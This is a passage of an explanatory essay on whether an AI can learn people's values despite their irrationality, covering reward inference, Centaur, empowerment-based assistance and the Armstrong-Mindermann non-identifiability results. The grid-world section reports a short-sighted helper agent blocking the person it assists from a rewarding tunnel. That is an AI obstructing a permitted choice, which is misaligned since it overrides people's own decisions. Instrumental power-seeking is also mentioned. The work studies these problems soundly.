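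On streets and traffic scenarios not used in training, this model's most probable action matched the person's 65% of the time in the crossing game and 72% in the driving game. A standard method that assumes people look ahead without limit was right 55% and 63% of the time. Modelling limited foresight therefore helps to predict what people do on a road, although looking only a short way ahead may be a sensible way to save effort rather than a mistake.

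It is less clear whether the model got closer to what people wanted. The rewards it inferred correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. So the model made better predictions while inferring fairly similar wants. Kim and colleagues also looked for links between inferred foresight and personality. In the driving game, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about impulsive movement had larger shifts in inferred foresight when a car was close ahead. But the measured shift wasn't very stable when they retrained the model, so this is weak evidence that the model had found something real about individuals.

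### Better predictions without better knowledge of wants

In both road games, a network that imitated people without using a reward function predicted their actions better than the foresight model did. The network was right 69% of the time in the crossing game and 79% in the driving game. An AI that only had to predict people's actions could therefore do without reward inference.

The most ambitious attempt at prediction is Centaur, a large language model presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Binz and colleagues made it by training Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 psychology experiments, covering 60,092 people and more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment in words and trained the model to predict only the people's responses. They did not build in a list of biases or an account of what people want. Their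 main assumption was that patterns of behaviour carry over from one experiment to another.

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on people whose choices weren't in its training data. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices people actually made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, converted from the scores in the paper.) It beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that compared them. It also did well on some experiments that weren't in its training data, including a game with three options, although the similar games it was trained on had either two options or more than three.

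In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. They took four tasks on which it had done especially well and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer J. A model following that order would have predicted J every time, but Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only the sequence of past choices, it still beat those models on two tasks. They suggest that it relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat their last answer.

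Centaur's predictions did get worse with each change, so it was using some of the missing information. An order to answer J is also an odd test of a model built to predict people, since the records that followed showed people not obeying it. Liu and Ding don't reject the general approach, but their results are a reason to be cautious about using Centaur in situations unlike its training data.

Even if a later model had none of these problems and correctly predicted how often the woman chooses the dessert at each time of day, an assistant still couldn't tell from those predictions what she wants. The forecast of the poker player's losses has the same limitation.

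Shah and colleagues' experiments show that a method can predict a person's moves well yet infer their rewards badly. One variant learned the planner and the rewards together, without the initial training on perfect planners. When the person was a perfect planner, this variant predicted 72% of their moves on new grids, more than any other method. Yet an AI that acted on its inferred rewards would have collected only about 3% of the possible reward. The method that knew some rewards in advance predicted 62% of the moves and recovered 87% of the reward. The first variant's network had probably learned to predict moves without making much use of the rewards, and nothing in the data penalised this.

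Good predictions can still help researchers build models of people's mistakes. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Binz and colleagues have used Centaur to revise simple models that people can understand until the models predict almost as well as Centaur. In the dessert example, this could lead researchers to replace a noise-only model, which can't match both percentages, with one that includes present bias. But a model in which the woman's tastes change between morning and evening would match both percentages equally well.

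## The case for giving people more options instead

An AI that didn't need to know what the woman wants wouldn't have to choose between those two models. It could make sure she is free to order the dessert or skip it, tonight and on later nights, and leave the decision to her. This is roughly what Cannell means by increasing people's empowerment. How well this would work depends partly on what the AI increases.

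### Measuring options in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of an individual's options. They wanted a general-purpose goal that would help an individual survive without requiring it to know much about the world. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, they compare a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a chimpanzee with high status and a person with plenty of money. Each has more options than others of its kind with less sugar, status or money.

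They found one in information theory. Treat a person's actions, A, as a message sent into the world, and the later state of the world, S′, as the message that arrives. The mutual information between the two is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the person did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is how much the actions reveal about what happens. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take over all the ways the person could distribute their actions:

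E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) defines it between a sequence of n actions and the state n steps later, so calculating empowerment requires choosing a horizon n.

Imagine a lift with eight buttons, each of which reliably goes to a different floor. Once we know which button the passenger pressed, no uncertainty remains, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) matters. That entropy is highest when the passenger is equally likely to go to each floor. With k outcomes that someone can reach for sure, it is

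k × (1/k) × log₂ k = log₂ k.

A lift that serves eight floors gives 3 bits, one that serves sixteen gives 4, and one that only goes to the basement gives 0. A second set of buttons for the same eight floors adds no bits.

If a fault sends the lift to a random floor whichever button the passenger presses, H(S′) is still 3 bits, but so is H(S′ | A), and the passenger's empowerment is zero. She may end up on any floor but has no control over which. Less serious faults reduce her empowerment without eliminating it. In a building with two floors, if each button sends the lift to the wrong floor 10% of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

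Empowerment is defined as a maximum over everything a person could do, so it does not depend on what she usually does. A passenger who has pressed the same button every evening for thirty years still has 3 bits of empowerment. The original measure therefore contains no model, good or bad, of how people choose.

Cannell points out that this definition can greatly overstate a person's options. Some strings of characters, short enough to type tonight, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Under the bare definition, that money is almost as available to you as the money in your bank account, even though you have no way of working out what to type. Cannell proposes counting only the states that someone is likely to reach, and adds that a version suited to human-level agents would probably need to consider their actual planning ability. This is a significant concession,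 because a person's planning ability is a large part of what bounded rationality describes.

### Why options might stand in for values

Suppose that twenty years from now one woman wants to sail around the world, another wants to breed orchids, and a third wants to found a school. This year, all three would do well to stay healthy, save money and keep their friends. The same steps help with very different goals, which alignment researchers call instrumental convergence. They usually cite it to warn that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gather power. Cannell instead uses it to argue that if power is useful for almost any goal, an AI can help people whose goals it doesn't know by gathering power for them.

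Cannell supports this with experiments in which artificial agents pursued only approximations of their own empowerment. In small grid worlds, they used keys, blocked lava and escaped from predators. In richer simulations, they learned to walk and open doors. He also cites research in which measures of this kind explained people's behaviour in video games better than the games' own scores did. As he says, these worlds are simple, and the agents often had a ready-made model of how their world worked. The results suggest that keeping options open is generally useful when you have no particular task, though these agents were acting only for themselves.

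The argument against having an AI simply learn each person's values and pursue them is that people change. Cannell argues in a reply under the essay that errors in a model of their values compound the further ahead it predicts. If a tenth of what an AI has right about a woman's priorities went out of date each year, 90% of it would still be right after one year, 35% after ten years, and about 0.5% after fifty. The rate is invented, but any steady rate of decay gives the same pattern. An AI that accounted for this would be very unsure what she will want in the distant future. Cannell claims that serving someone under that much uncertainty amounts to maximising their empowerment, at least for a wide class of possible values.

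A simple case illustrates the claim. Suppose the woman will want exactly one of sixteen outcomes and the AI has no idea which. A plan that leaves eight of them within her reach gives her 3 bits of empowerment and has a 50% chance of including the right one. A plan that leaves two gives her 1 bit and a 12.5% chance. With E bits of empowerment, the chance is 2^E/16, so the plan with the most empowerment is the most likely to give her what she wants. If the AI could instead secure one outcome for her in advance, that would be better than leaving her eight only if the AI were more than 50% sure of its guess.

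This calculation assumes that she picks the right outcome when the time comes. If she does so only 80% of the time, the eight options give her a 40% chance and the two options 10%, so eight is still clearly better. The AI therefore doesn't need to know how often she errs, as long as she doesn't err much more often with more options. That may not hold for the shopper who has ten seconds to choose among forty kinds of yoghurt.

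Cannell also states the argument as a limit. Write r(w) for how much the person wants a state of the world w, E(w) for how much power they have in it, and plan[…] for the course of action that scores highest on whatever is in the brackets. In the notation used here, he claims that

lim (γ → 1) plan[E(w₀) + γE(w₁) + γ²E(w₂) + …] ≈ plan[r(w₀) + γr(w₁) + γ²r(w₂) + …].

The closer the future comes to counting as much as the present, the more the plan that gives a person the most power resembles the plan that gives them the most of what they want. The plans can be similar even if the totals they maximise are different.

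For example, suppose a woman can spend a bonus on a holiday worth 10 to her now and then get 1 a year from her ordinary income, or invest the bonus and get nothing this year but 2 in every later year. With γ at 0.9, the holiday comes to 10 + 9 = 19 and the investment to 18, so she should take the holiday. With γ at 0.99, the totals are 109 and 198, so she should invest. An AI that maximized only her long-term options would invest the bonus either way. This would serve her badly at 0.9, but at 0.99 it would serve her well without the AI needing to know what she was saving for.

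Cannell says that existing convergence theorems indicate the limit, but he doesn't derive it himself. He also assumes that a person's values are close to some unknown utility function, normally with a constant discount factor. The woman who orders dessert only in the evening doesn't fit this assumption. Others in the thread disputed the claim for several reasons, including that an AI devoted to someone's power would never want them to use it.

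Cannell's reply to that last complaint explains the "almost" in his title. He agrees that a $100 meal trades options for pleasure, and that an AI maximising long-term empowerment would always oppose it. He would therefore use empowerment for the long term and a learned model of human values for the short term, which he expects to be much easier to model. Most short-term wants may be easier to model, but the dessert, the crisps and the Friday poker are short-term wants too. Cannell therefore leaves reward inference to handle the part of people's values where lapses are hardest to tell from preferences. He also suggests matching the AI's discount factor to the person's own, although it may not be possible to infer that from their bank statements.

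### Why Cannell thinks engineers could build it

Cannell's remaining argument is about engineering. A selfish AI would predict many possible futures, find itself in each one, estimate how much power it has there, and steer towards the futures where it has most. An altruistic AI could do the same, except that it would find other people in those futures and estimate their power. Both need a good world model and a workable approximation of empowerment, so a technical obstacle to one is usually an obstacle to the other. Cannell thinks a sceptic who rejects this has to deny that power serves most goals, that AIs would find it useful to seek power approximately, or that they would learn models of themselves and others. One commenter answered that a sceptic could accept all three points and still reject the conclusion, and found no compelling argument against that position in the essay.

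If Cannell is right, nobody has to write down what people value, but somebody still has to settle who the people are. The AI must recognise the same person in a predicted future after they have aged, changed their mind or altered their brain. Cannell accepts that this is a real difficulty, but thinks any other goal involving people would raise it too.

Another advantage of an AI that maximised people's empowerment is that it should have a reason to give up control to them, because power over a very capable AI would give them many more options. Cannell even suggests that it might eventually turn over all its computing resources to people and conclude that it no longer needed to exist.

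### Whose knowledge of the world

To calculate I(A; S′), an AI needs the probability of each later state given each action, and those probabilities must come from somebody's world model. Suppose a man believes that two roads lead from his village to two different towns, but a flood has washed out the bridge on one of the roads. He has 1 bit of empowerment according to his own beliefs, but none according to an AI that knows about the flood, because he can reach only one town. An AI that relied on his beliefs would see no reason to repair the bridge.

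Cannell's answer about the child and the fence has the same basis. In the child's world model, opening the fence adds places to go, but the AI's model includes the fall. The child's desire to get past the fence plays no part in the decision.

The proposal is strongest here because the AI never has to sort the child's actions into wants and mistakes. An assistant that manages the poker player's account could reason the same way. It predicts that he would lose the £1,000 and have fewer options without it, so it leaves the limit at £50. It doesn't need to decide whether he enjoys or regrets losing £50 on a Friday.

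The assistant does have to predict that he would play, however. Cannell writes that an AI may need to model people's values and ways of thinking in some detail to predict how they will act and react, but he claims that differences between individuals' values stop mattering when the AI plans for the long term. So the claim that an AI needn't model human irrationality is best read as being about inference, since the AI would still have a good deal to predict.

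### Helpers in grid worlds

A small version of the idea already existed when Cannell wrote his essay. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained artificial helpers to assist another agent, the leader, without information about the leader's reward function. The helpers earned more reward when the leader could reach more states. When every action has a predictable result, as in the working lift, counting reachable states is equivalent to measuring empowerment and is much easier to compute.

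In Cannell's summary of the experiments, a helper in a simple grid world opened a door for the leader. If the helper planned far enough ahead, it also left the way clear to a tunnel with a large reward at the end. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the leader from entering the tunnel.

An invented map shows how the horizon can make this difference. Suppose a five-by-five room of 25 squares has a tunnel of 7 squares leading off it. A leader in the middle of the room can reach 13 squares within two moves, counting the one it is on, which gives log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. In the middle of the tunnel it can reach only 5, or about 2.3 bits, so a helper that looks two moves ahead has a reason to keep the leader in the room. Over a horizon long enough to cross the whole map, a leader with free access to the tunnel can reach all 32 squares, or 5 bits. A leader shut out of the tunnel can reach only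 25, or about 4.6 bits, so a helper that looks this far ahead does better by moving aside.

The helper's reward depends only on where the leader is able to go, so its model of the leader includes no goals or errors, though the leader's habits may still affect what the helper learns when they train together. Yet the short-sighted helper behaved as if entering the tunnel were a mistake, even though the reward was there. An AI that has no concept of human error can still overrule people. In a maze, researchers can lengthen the helper's horizon until it stops blocking the leader. It is much harder to know how far ahead an AI would have to look before it stopped obstructing someone's choice of career.

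Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried a game of tag, in which helpers had to stop opponents from catching the leader. Helpers rewarded for giving the leader more options did even better than helpers trained directly for the task. Cannell suspects this is because the number of options changes constantly, which gives the helper more frequent feedback. He is enthusiastic about scaling the approach up, but he doubts this formula would work in a realistic world without substantial changes.

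### Measuring what people's actions change

Counting reachable states becomes impractical when there are very many. Du and colleagues, whose assistant helped people land a simulated lunar craft, estimated empowerment by trying random actions. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks to estimate it from experience.

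Their helper acts alongside a human, and the algorithm stores what happens. From these records the networks learn to assign lists of numbers to situations, written φ, φ′ and ψ, so that multiplying two lists together gives a high score when a later state g tends to follow from the situation and a low score when it doesn't. The helper's reward is

[φ(situation, helper's action, human's action) − φ′(situation, helper's action)] · ψ(g).

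Only the first list takes the human's action into account, so the reward is roughly the logarithm of how many times more likely g becomes once we know what the human did. Its average over many actions and outcomes is the mutual information between the human's actions and the future. A standard reinforcement learning method then adjusts the helper's behaviour to increase it.

Suppose a woman stands where four corridors meet. Each leads to a different room, and she chooses each equally often. Before she moves, the chance that she will end up in the left-hand room is 25%. Once we see her turn left, it is 100%, four times higher, so the helper's reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If locked doors force her into the same room whichever way she turns, seeing her move doesn't change the probability, and the reward is 0. The helper can therefore learn to unlock doors without knowing which room she likes.

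Ellis and colleagues call this quantity effective empowerment. The original definition takes a maximum over everything the person could do, while effective empowerment uses what the person actually does. The algorithm therefore needs a human policy as input, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With all four doors open, the woman's channel capacity is still 2 bits, but if she always turns left, her effective empowerment is zero. A helper trained on her behaviour gains nothing by unlocking doors that she never uses.

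Effective empowerment does not distinguish systematic errors from other regular habits. The man who finishes the crisps on 95 evenings out of 100 can eat them or leave them, so his channel capacity is 1 bit, but his behaviour is so regular that his effective empowerment is only about 0.29 bits. It would be the same if he left the crisps on 95 evenings and ate them on 5. The helper's model of his behaviour may be very accurate, but it does not include whether either habit is a mistake. His effective empowerment would rise if he became less predictable, which could happen because he had gained some self-control or because he had started choosing at random.

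Myers and colleagues also ran experiments in which the human's policy changes alongside the helper's, which is useful because people adapt to whoever is helping them. But Ellis and colleagues point out that this research has mostly used simple worlds resembling grids or video games. They also describe the methods as a special case of assistance games, with empowerment as a proxy for the reward function that only the person knows.

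### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming. A familiar complaint about coding assistants is that they begin helpfully, then write a long block of code based on a wrong guess, and the programmer has to find and fix the part that went wrong. Ellis and colleagues train the assistant to write whatever is obvious and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

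The training rule is simple. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. Let q(i) be the probability that a language model gives to the next i tokens (short pieces of text) that the author actually wrote. Then choose the longest continuation for which

−log₂ q(i) < η,

which is the same as requiring q(i) to be above 2^−η. The researchers set the threshold η, and the assistant learns to write exactly the chosen continuation and nothing more. For example, suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 95%, 90%, 95% and 50%. Multiplied together one by one, these come to 95%, 86%, 81% and 41%. With η at 0.32, the cut-off is about 80%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

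Ellis and colleagues connect this rule with effective empowerment through an inequality. The mutual information between the next token and the future text can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token).

Writing an easily predicted token gives the programmer very little influence over how the program turns out, so they lose almost nothing by letting the assistant write it. The inequality is less informative about tokens that are hard to predict. An arbitrary variable name may be as hard to guess as the choice between two algorithms, though much less depends on the name.

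The rule contains a fairly rich model of a person, since q(i) is a language model's estimate of what someone would write next. In a summary for general readers, the researchers describe the training material as text that the assistant is confident every human would write. The rule therefore models programmers in general, and it can adjust to an individual only from what that person has typed so far. Google's language model Gemma-3-27B-it wrote the "human" training programs in these experiments, making one attempt at each of 4,138 competition problems, and the researchers kept the attempts whether or not they worked.

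In the first test, the same Gemma model played a programmer working on 554 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. At each turn it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own. Assistants trained with the rule raised its success rate by 192% on average, compared with a version trained on continuations chosen without regard to predictability. They also scored higher on a measure that rewards correct programs and penalizes the amount of text the programmer has to read and write. Results on both measures were similar when a second language model played the programmer. This is good evidence that the rule makes an assistant useful to a simulated programmer, but weaker evidence about real programmers, because a language model stood in for people in both training and testing.

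The researchers therefore ran a study with 18 people. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew it. One assistant used the new rule, and the other was the same underlying model without the training, limited to 20-token suggestions. In a pilot study, these had appeared to be the strongest versions of each assistant.

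| | Trained with the rule | Untrained, limited to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 people out of 18. If participants had no real preference, a majority at least this large for the new assistant would occur about 1.5% of the time (reported p = 0.015). With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. Participants also found the new assistant's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

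The acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, a rise of about two percentage points. Because the new assistant made far fewer suggestions, people accepted fewer overall, around 17 each compared with 21. They seem to have liked it mainly because it interrupted less and left less to clean up. The study used a threshold of η = 4, which lets a continuation go on until its probability falls to about 6%. The assistant in the simulation stopped at 80%, so the one in the study could suggest much less likely text.

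These are the most realistic results so far for an assistant trained to empower people, and they suggest that people like an AI that leaves decisions to them. But the experiment lasted minutes, and Cannell's argument depends on a long horizon. Cannell's limit applies as the discount factor approaches one, whereas Ellis and colleagues set it to zero in their version of effective empowerment. The coding assistant's success therefore lends little support to the claim that pursuing power and pursuing values require the same plans in the long run.

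The training rule also teaches the assistant to reproduce people's systematic errors, because it teaches the assistant to write whatever is predictable, and systematic errors are predictable. Suppose a programmer nearly always forgets to handle an empty list. A language model that has learned this will give a high probability to code without the check, and the assistant will write that code for her.

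## Whether behaviour can show which choices are mistakes

To stop the coding assistant from leaving out the check, someone has to classify the programmer's habit as a mistake. That is easy when the program crashes and she wanted it to run. The commenter in the 2022 thread doubted that an AI could make such classifications in general, and called the problem ill-posed. Here, a problem is ill-posed if the data fit more than one answer. If a friend multiplies two numbers and gets 12, we can't work out from the result, however often she repeats it, whether she started with 3 and 4 or with 2 and 6. Similarly, different combinations of wants and errors may produce the same behaviour.

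### Explanations that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised and proved this suspicion in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a planner applied to a reward function, and they suppose that the AI already knows how the person would act in every situation. Further observation would teach the AI nothing, but it would still have to work out which planner and which reward function produced the behaviour.

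Suppose the man with the crisps finishes them every evening without exception. At least four explanations fit.

| How he chooses | Reward for eating | Reward for leaving them | What an AI pursuing that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Open another bag |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Take the bag away |
| Eats crisps whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
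| Gives in to any food within reach | 0 | 1 | Take the bag away |

His friends might offer the explanation in the bottom row. The other three can be constructed for any behaviour. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Another reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner take the lowest, which produces the same behaviour. The third writes the behaviour into the planner, so the reward function makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs of planner and reward function degenerate.

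The reversed explanation, that the man always takes the option with the lowest reward, seems sensible for crisps. But he also pulls his hand away from a hot pan, so the same explanation implies that he wants to burn his hand. Nothing he does can rule this out, although nobody believes it.

Any behaviour is compatible with every reward function, because a planner that ignores rewards could produce it whatever the rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann add a bound from earlier research. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it could. For example, suppose the AI can only take the bag away or open another, and the man values one of these at 1 and the other at −1. If the AI picks the wrong one, he ends up 2 worse off than if it had picked the right one, which is the most he can lose. If it tosses a coin, he loses 1 on average, whichever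 he wants. The bound is for an AI with no idea how people choose, and nobody is that ignorant in practice.

### When more observation helps

Reward inference also has milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Seeing someone in too few situations creates a more troublesome one. The colleague who walks past two cafés to reach a third may like its coffee or its quiet tables. If we assume that he chooses well, we can help settle which by seeing whether he still goes there when it is noisy. An observer who sees optimal choices in enough different environments can in principle recover the reward function, except for its scale.

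That strategy depends on knowing the planner. Suppose we put the crisps in a cupboard and the man leaves them there. Perhaps he never wanted the crisps and is tempted only by food in plain sight, or perhaps he does want them, but not enough to get up. Some further experiments would make one of these accounts less plausible, but the degenerate explanations would fit every result.

Even when the observer knows the planner, a single environment can leave a great deal open. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people whose discounting doesn't follow a constant factor γ. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, each one step after the last. The person, whom we can call Omar, discounts hyperbolically with k at 1. Before he joins,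 the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1,

so joining beats going home, which is worth 0. Once he is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home. Omar is naive, like Alice with her doughnuts. Someone who foresaw the change of mind would never have joined.

Suppose Phil discounts in the same way as Omar but has different wants. Phil enjoys signing up for things (+1), dislikes exercise (−1) and would get nothing from it later (0). Joining is worth +1 to him and exercising −1, exactly as for Omar. If both choose by a Boltzmann version of the naive planner with β at 1, each joins about 73% of the time and, once a member, exercises about 27% of the time. An observer who knew precisely how they discount still couldn't tell them apart from these choices. But with a constant γ of 0.99, exercising would be worth about +13.7 to Omar and still −1 to Phil, so an AI should probably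 push Omar to exercise and leave Phil alone.

Phil is invented, but Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises for people like Omar in nearly all environments where every episode eventually ends. For any reward function, another one produces the same behaviour but makes different choices optimal under a given constant γ, unless γ equals the weight the person puts on the next step (0.5 for Omar). They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to describe such people's preferences.

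The theorem applies to one environment at a time. A gym with instant results would show the difference between the two men, since exercise there would be worth +14 to Omar and −1 to Phil. More varied observation therefore seems able to reduce this ambiguity. As with the woman's dessert, though, observation can't supply a reason for judging Omar by a constant γ rather than by what he wants at each moment.

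Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can also make its behaviour hard to predict. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system chooses optimally according to its own world model. One example is a medical AI whose choices in training fit two different models of a disease. The best treatment for patients who also take a blood-pressure drug depends on which model is used, so the AI's past behaviour doesn't show how it would treat them. In other cases, past behaviour does rule out some choices.

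### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists also face rival theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post explaining Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. We can dismiss the angels as needless, but a physicist who kept them would make the same predictions. Theories of what a person wants are different, because an AI acts on them. In a comment under the post, a reader imagines someone who drinks coffee every day and never takes heroin. In one theory the coffee is a mistake, and in another the mistake is avoiding heroin, since the person would be happy and want more after trying it. Both theories can predict the same behaviour, but nobody would want an AI to act on the one about heroin.

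Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that a preference for simplicity can't be relied on to pick the right theory. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take any planner p and reward function R that fit the behaviour, including the true ones. A program that produces both needs only one further instruction, to apply p to R, in order to produce the behaviour:

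K(behaviour) ≤ K(p, R) + a,

where a is the length of that instruction. The recipe for a degenerate pair starts from the behaviour and adds a few short instructions of total length b:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(behaviour) + b.

Putting the two together,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

If a and b total 20 bits, no explanation can be more than 20 bits simpler than a degenerate one. The same reasoning applies to the true pair with both signs reversed, which adds only two minus signs.

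The proof assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. In a rigged language, the single character "0" could stand for the true pair, which would then be the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, although there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". They also consider measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't solve it either, because one could divide life's situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair for each.

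However, an explanation can be nearly as simple as another without being nearly as probable. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of length. If the true pair were 20 bits shorter than its rivals, it would start out about a million times as probable as each of them. The theorems don't rule this out, so simplicity might still identify the true pair.

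To close the gap, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones because it has to contain information about what counts as a mistake. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that error would have to include its size for each person and the reason it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also vary. In another study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which answer to a puzzle is rational after hearing an argument. Separating wants from mistakes therefore requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. If that information took 1,000 bits, a preference for shorter pairs would strongly favour the degenerate ones.

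Armstrong and Mindermann say this part is a conjecture. If the brain contains one process that works like a reward function and another that works like a planner, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might be a description of those two processes. Describing the true pair would then take hardly any extra bits. The question remains open because nobody can calculate the lengths of these descriptions for a real person.

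A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, raised the same point about an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which made the true pair's complexity an assumption of a theorem. The reviewer called this a strong assumption without justification and warned that the constants could be large enough to make the results unimpressive. The reviewer found the explanation in the rebuttal convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little novelty in the first theorem, which closely follows a 2017 result about AIs that receive corrupted rewards.

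Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about people without any experiments on them, and that existing methods perform close enough to the people they learn from despite the ambiguity. Experiments could show how often the ambiguity matters, but they couldn't disprove a theorem that assumes the AI has unlimited data. Whether close performance is good enough depends on how well the person was doing, as with the taxi drivers and the poker player.

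### Why perfect prediction isn't enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar position without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes all the difficulties of collecting data and computing answers, but he thinks it remains wide open.

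Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a human expert would only allow an AI to imitate the expert. The copy might work faster and never get tired, but it would make the same choices. To improve on the expert, the AI needs to know which parts of their behaviour to leave out, and only a model of their mistakes can specify that. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". The usual way of training an AI rewards accurate prediction, which doesn't separate the expert's mistakes from the rest of their behaviour.

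Christiano allows that the problem is manageable in narrow tasks. Someone driving from one place to another behaves almost rationally, so a simple model of noise is nearly right. Designing a city or running a company has such wide-ranging consequences that no simple model of error fits. He also doubts that scientists can discover what people value by studying the brain. If we asked what evolution optimised the human brain for, the best principled answer would probably be reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. He thinks we may well learn from cognitive science that the question wasn't well defined.

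### Where the missing premises could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI needs normative assumptions, and they hope that a few simple ones will let it learn the rest from data. Such assumptions are already common. Examples include Boltzmann rationality and the premise, used in some methods for learning people's biases, that people plan almost optimally. Another normative assumption, that people don't want to burn their hands, rules out the reversed explanation.

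People don't supply the missing assumptions by saying what they want, because speaking is also behaviour, and the AI in the theorem already knows everything they would say. The poker player tells his friends he would like to stop at £10, but a planner that produces his £50 loss can also produce that statement and a claim to regret the loss.

Suppose an AI starts out thinking it equally likely that he does or doesn't want to stop at £10. It assumes that 90% of people who want to stop would say so, and that 30% of people who don't would say the same to please their friends. His statement then raises the probability that he wants to stop to

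(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

If the AI instead assumed that both groups say it 60% of the time, the statement would leave the probability at 50%. So what he says is evidence only once the AI has assumed something about how what people say relates to what they want. The AI can't learn the 90% and 30% figures by watching people, because it would first need to know which of them really wanted to stop.

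It seems hard to deny that at least some of what people say is evidence of what they want. If none of it were, it is difficult to see what would be. The disagreements are about how much weight to give a statement when it conflicts with action, and which statement to use when there are several. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed people's assessments of their own values, so even a rule to believe whatever people say must also specify how to ask them.

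Another possible source is the process behind the behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice (a different Alice from the one in the doughnut example) playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find a step that estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, or one that estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below 50%.

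This would be real progress, because different procedures can produce identical behaviour. But it helps only if we know what the parts of the procedure mean, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in practice we could watch Alice on other evenings, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but they say that observers who do this already rely on many normative assumptions about people.

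The last source is the psychology people share. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, starts from the fact that people routinely work out each other's goals, even from actions that fail. Someone who sees a man pushing a door marked "pull" knows he wants to get through it. Since the theorems apply to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone.

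An AI could presumably learn many of these shared judgements from what people write and say about each other, and researchers could check how well it predicts them. That would probably be enough to identify the mistakes in the door and hot pan examples. It would help less where people's judgements differ, as they did when about half the participants in the restaurant study said the traveller preferred the café. Even an AI that predicted perfectly what most people would call a mistake would have to assume that most people are right before it could use their judgements to tell which choices are mistakes.

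### The same dispute in economics
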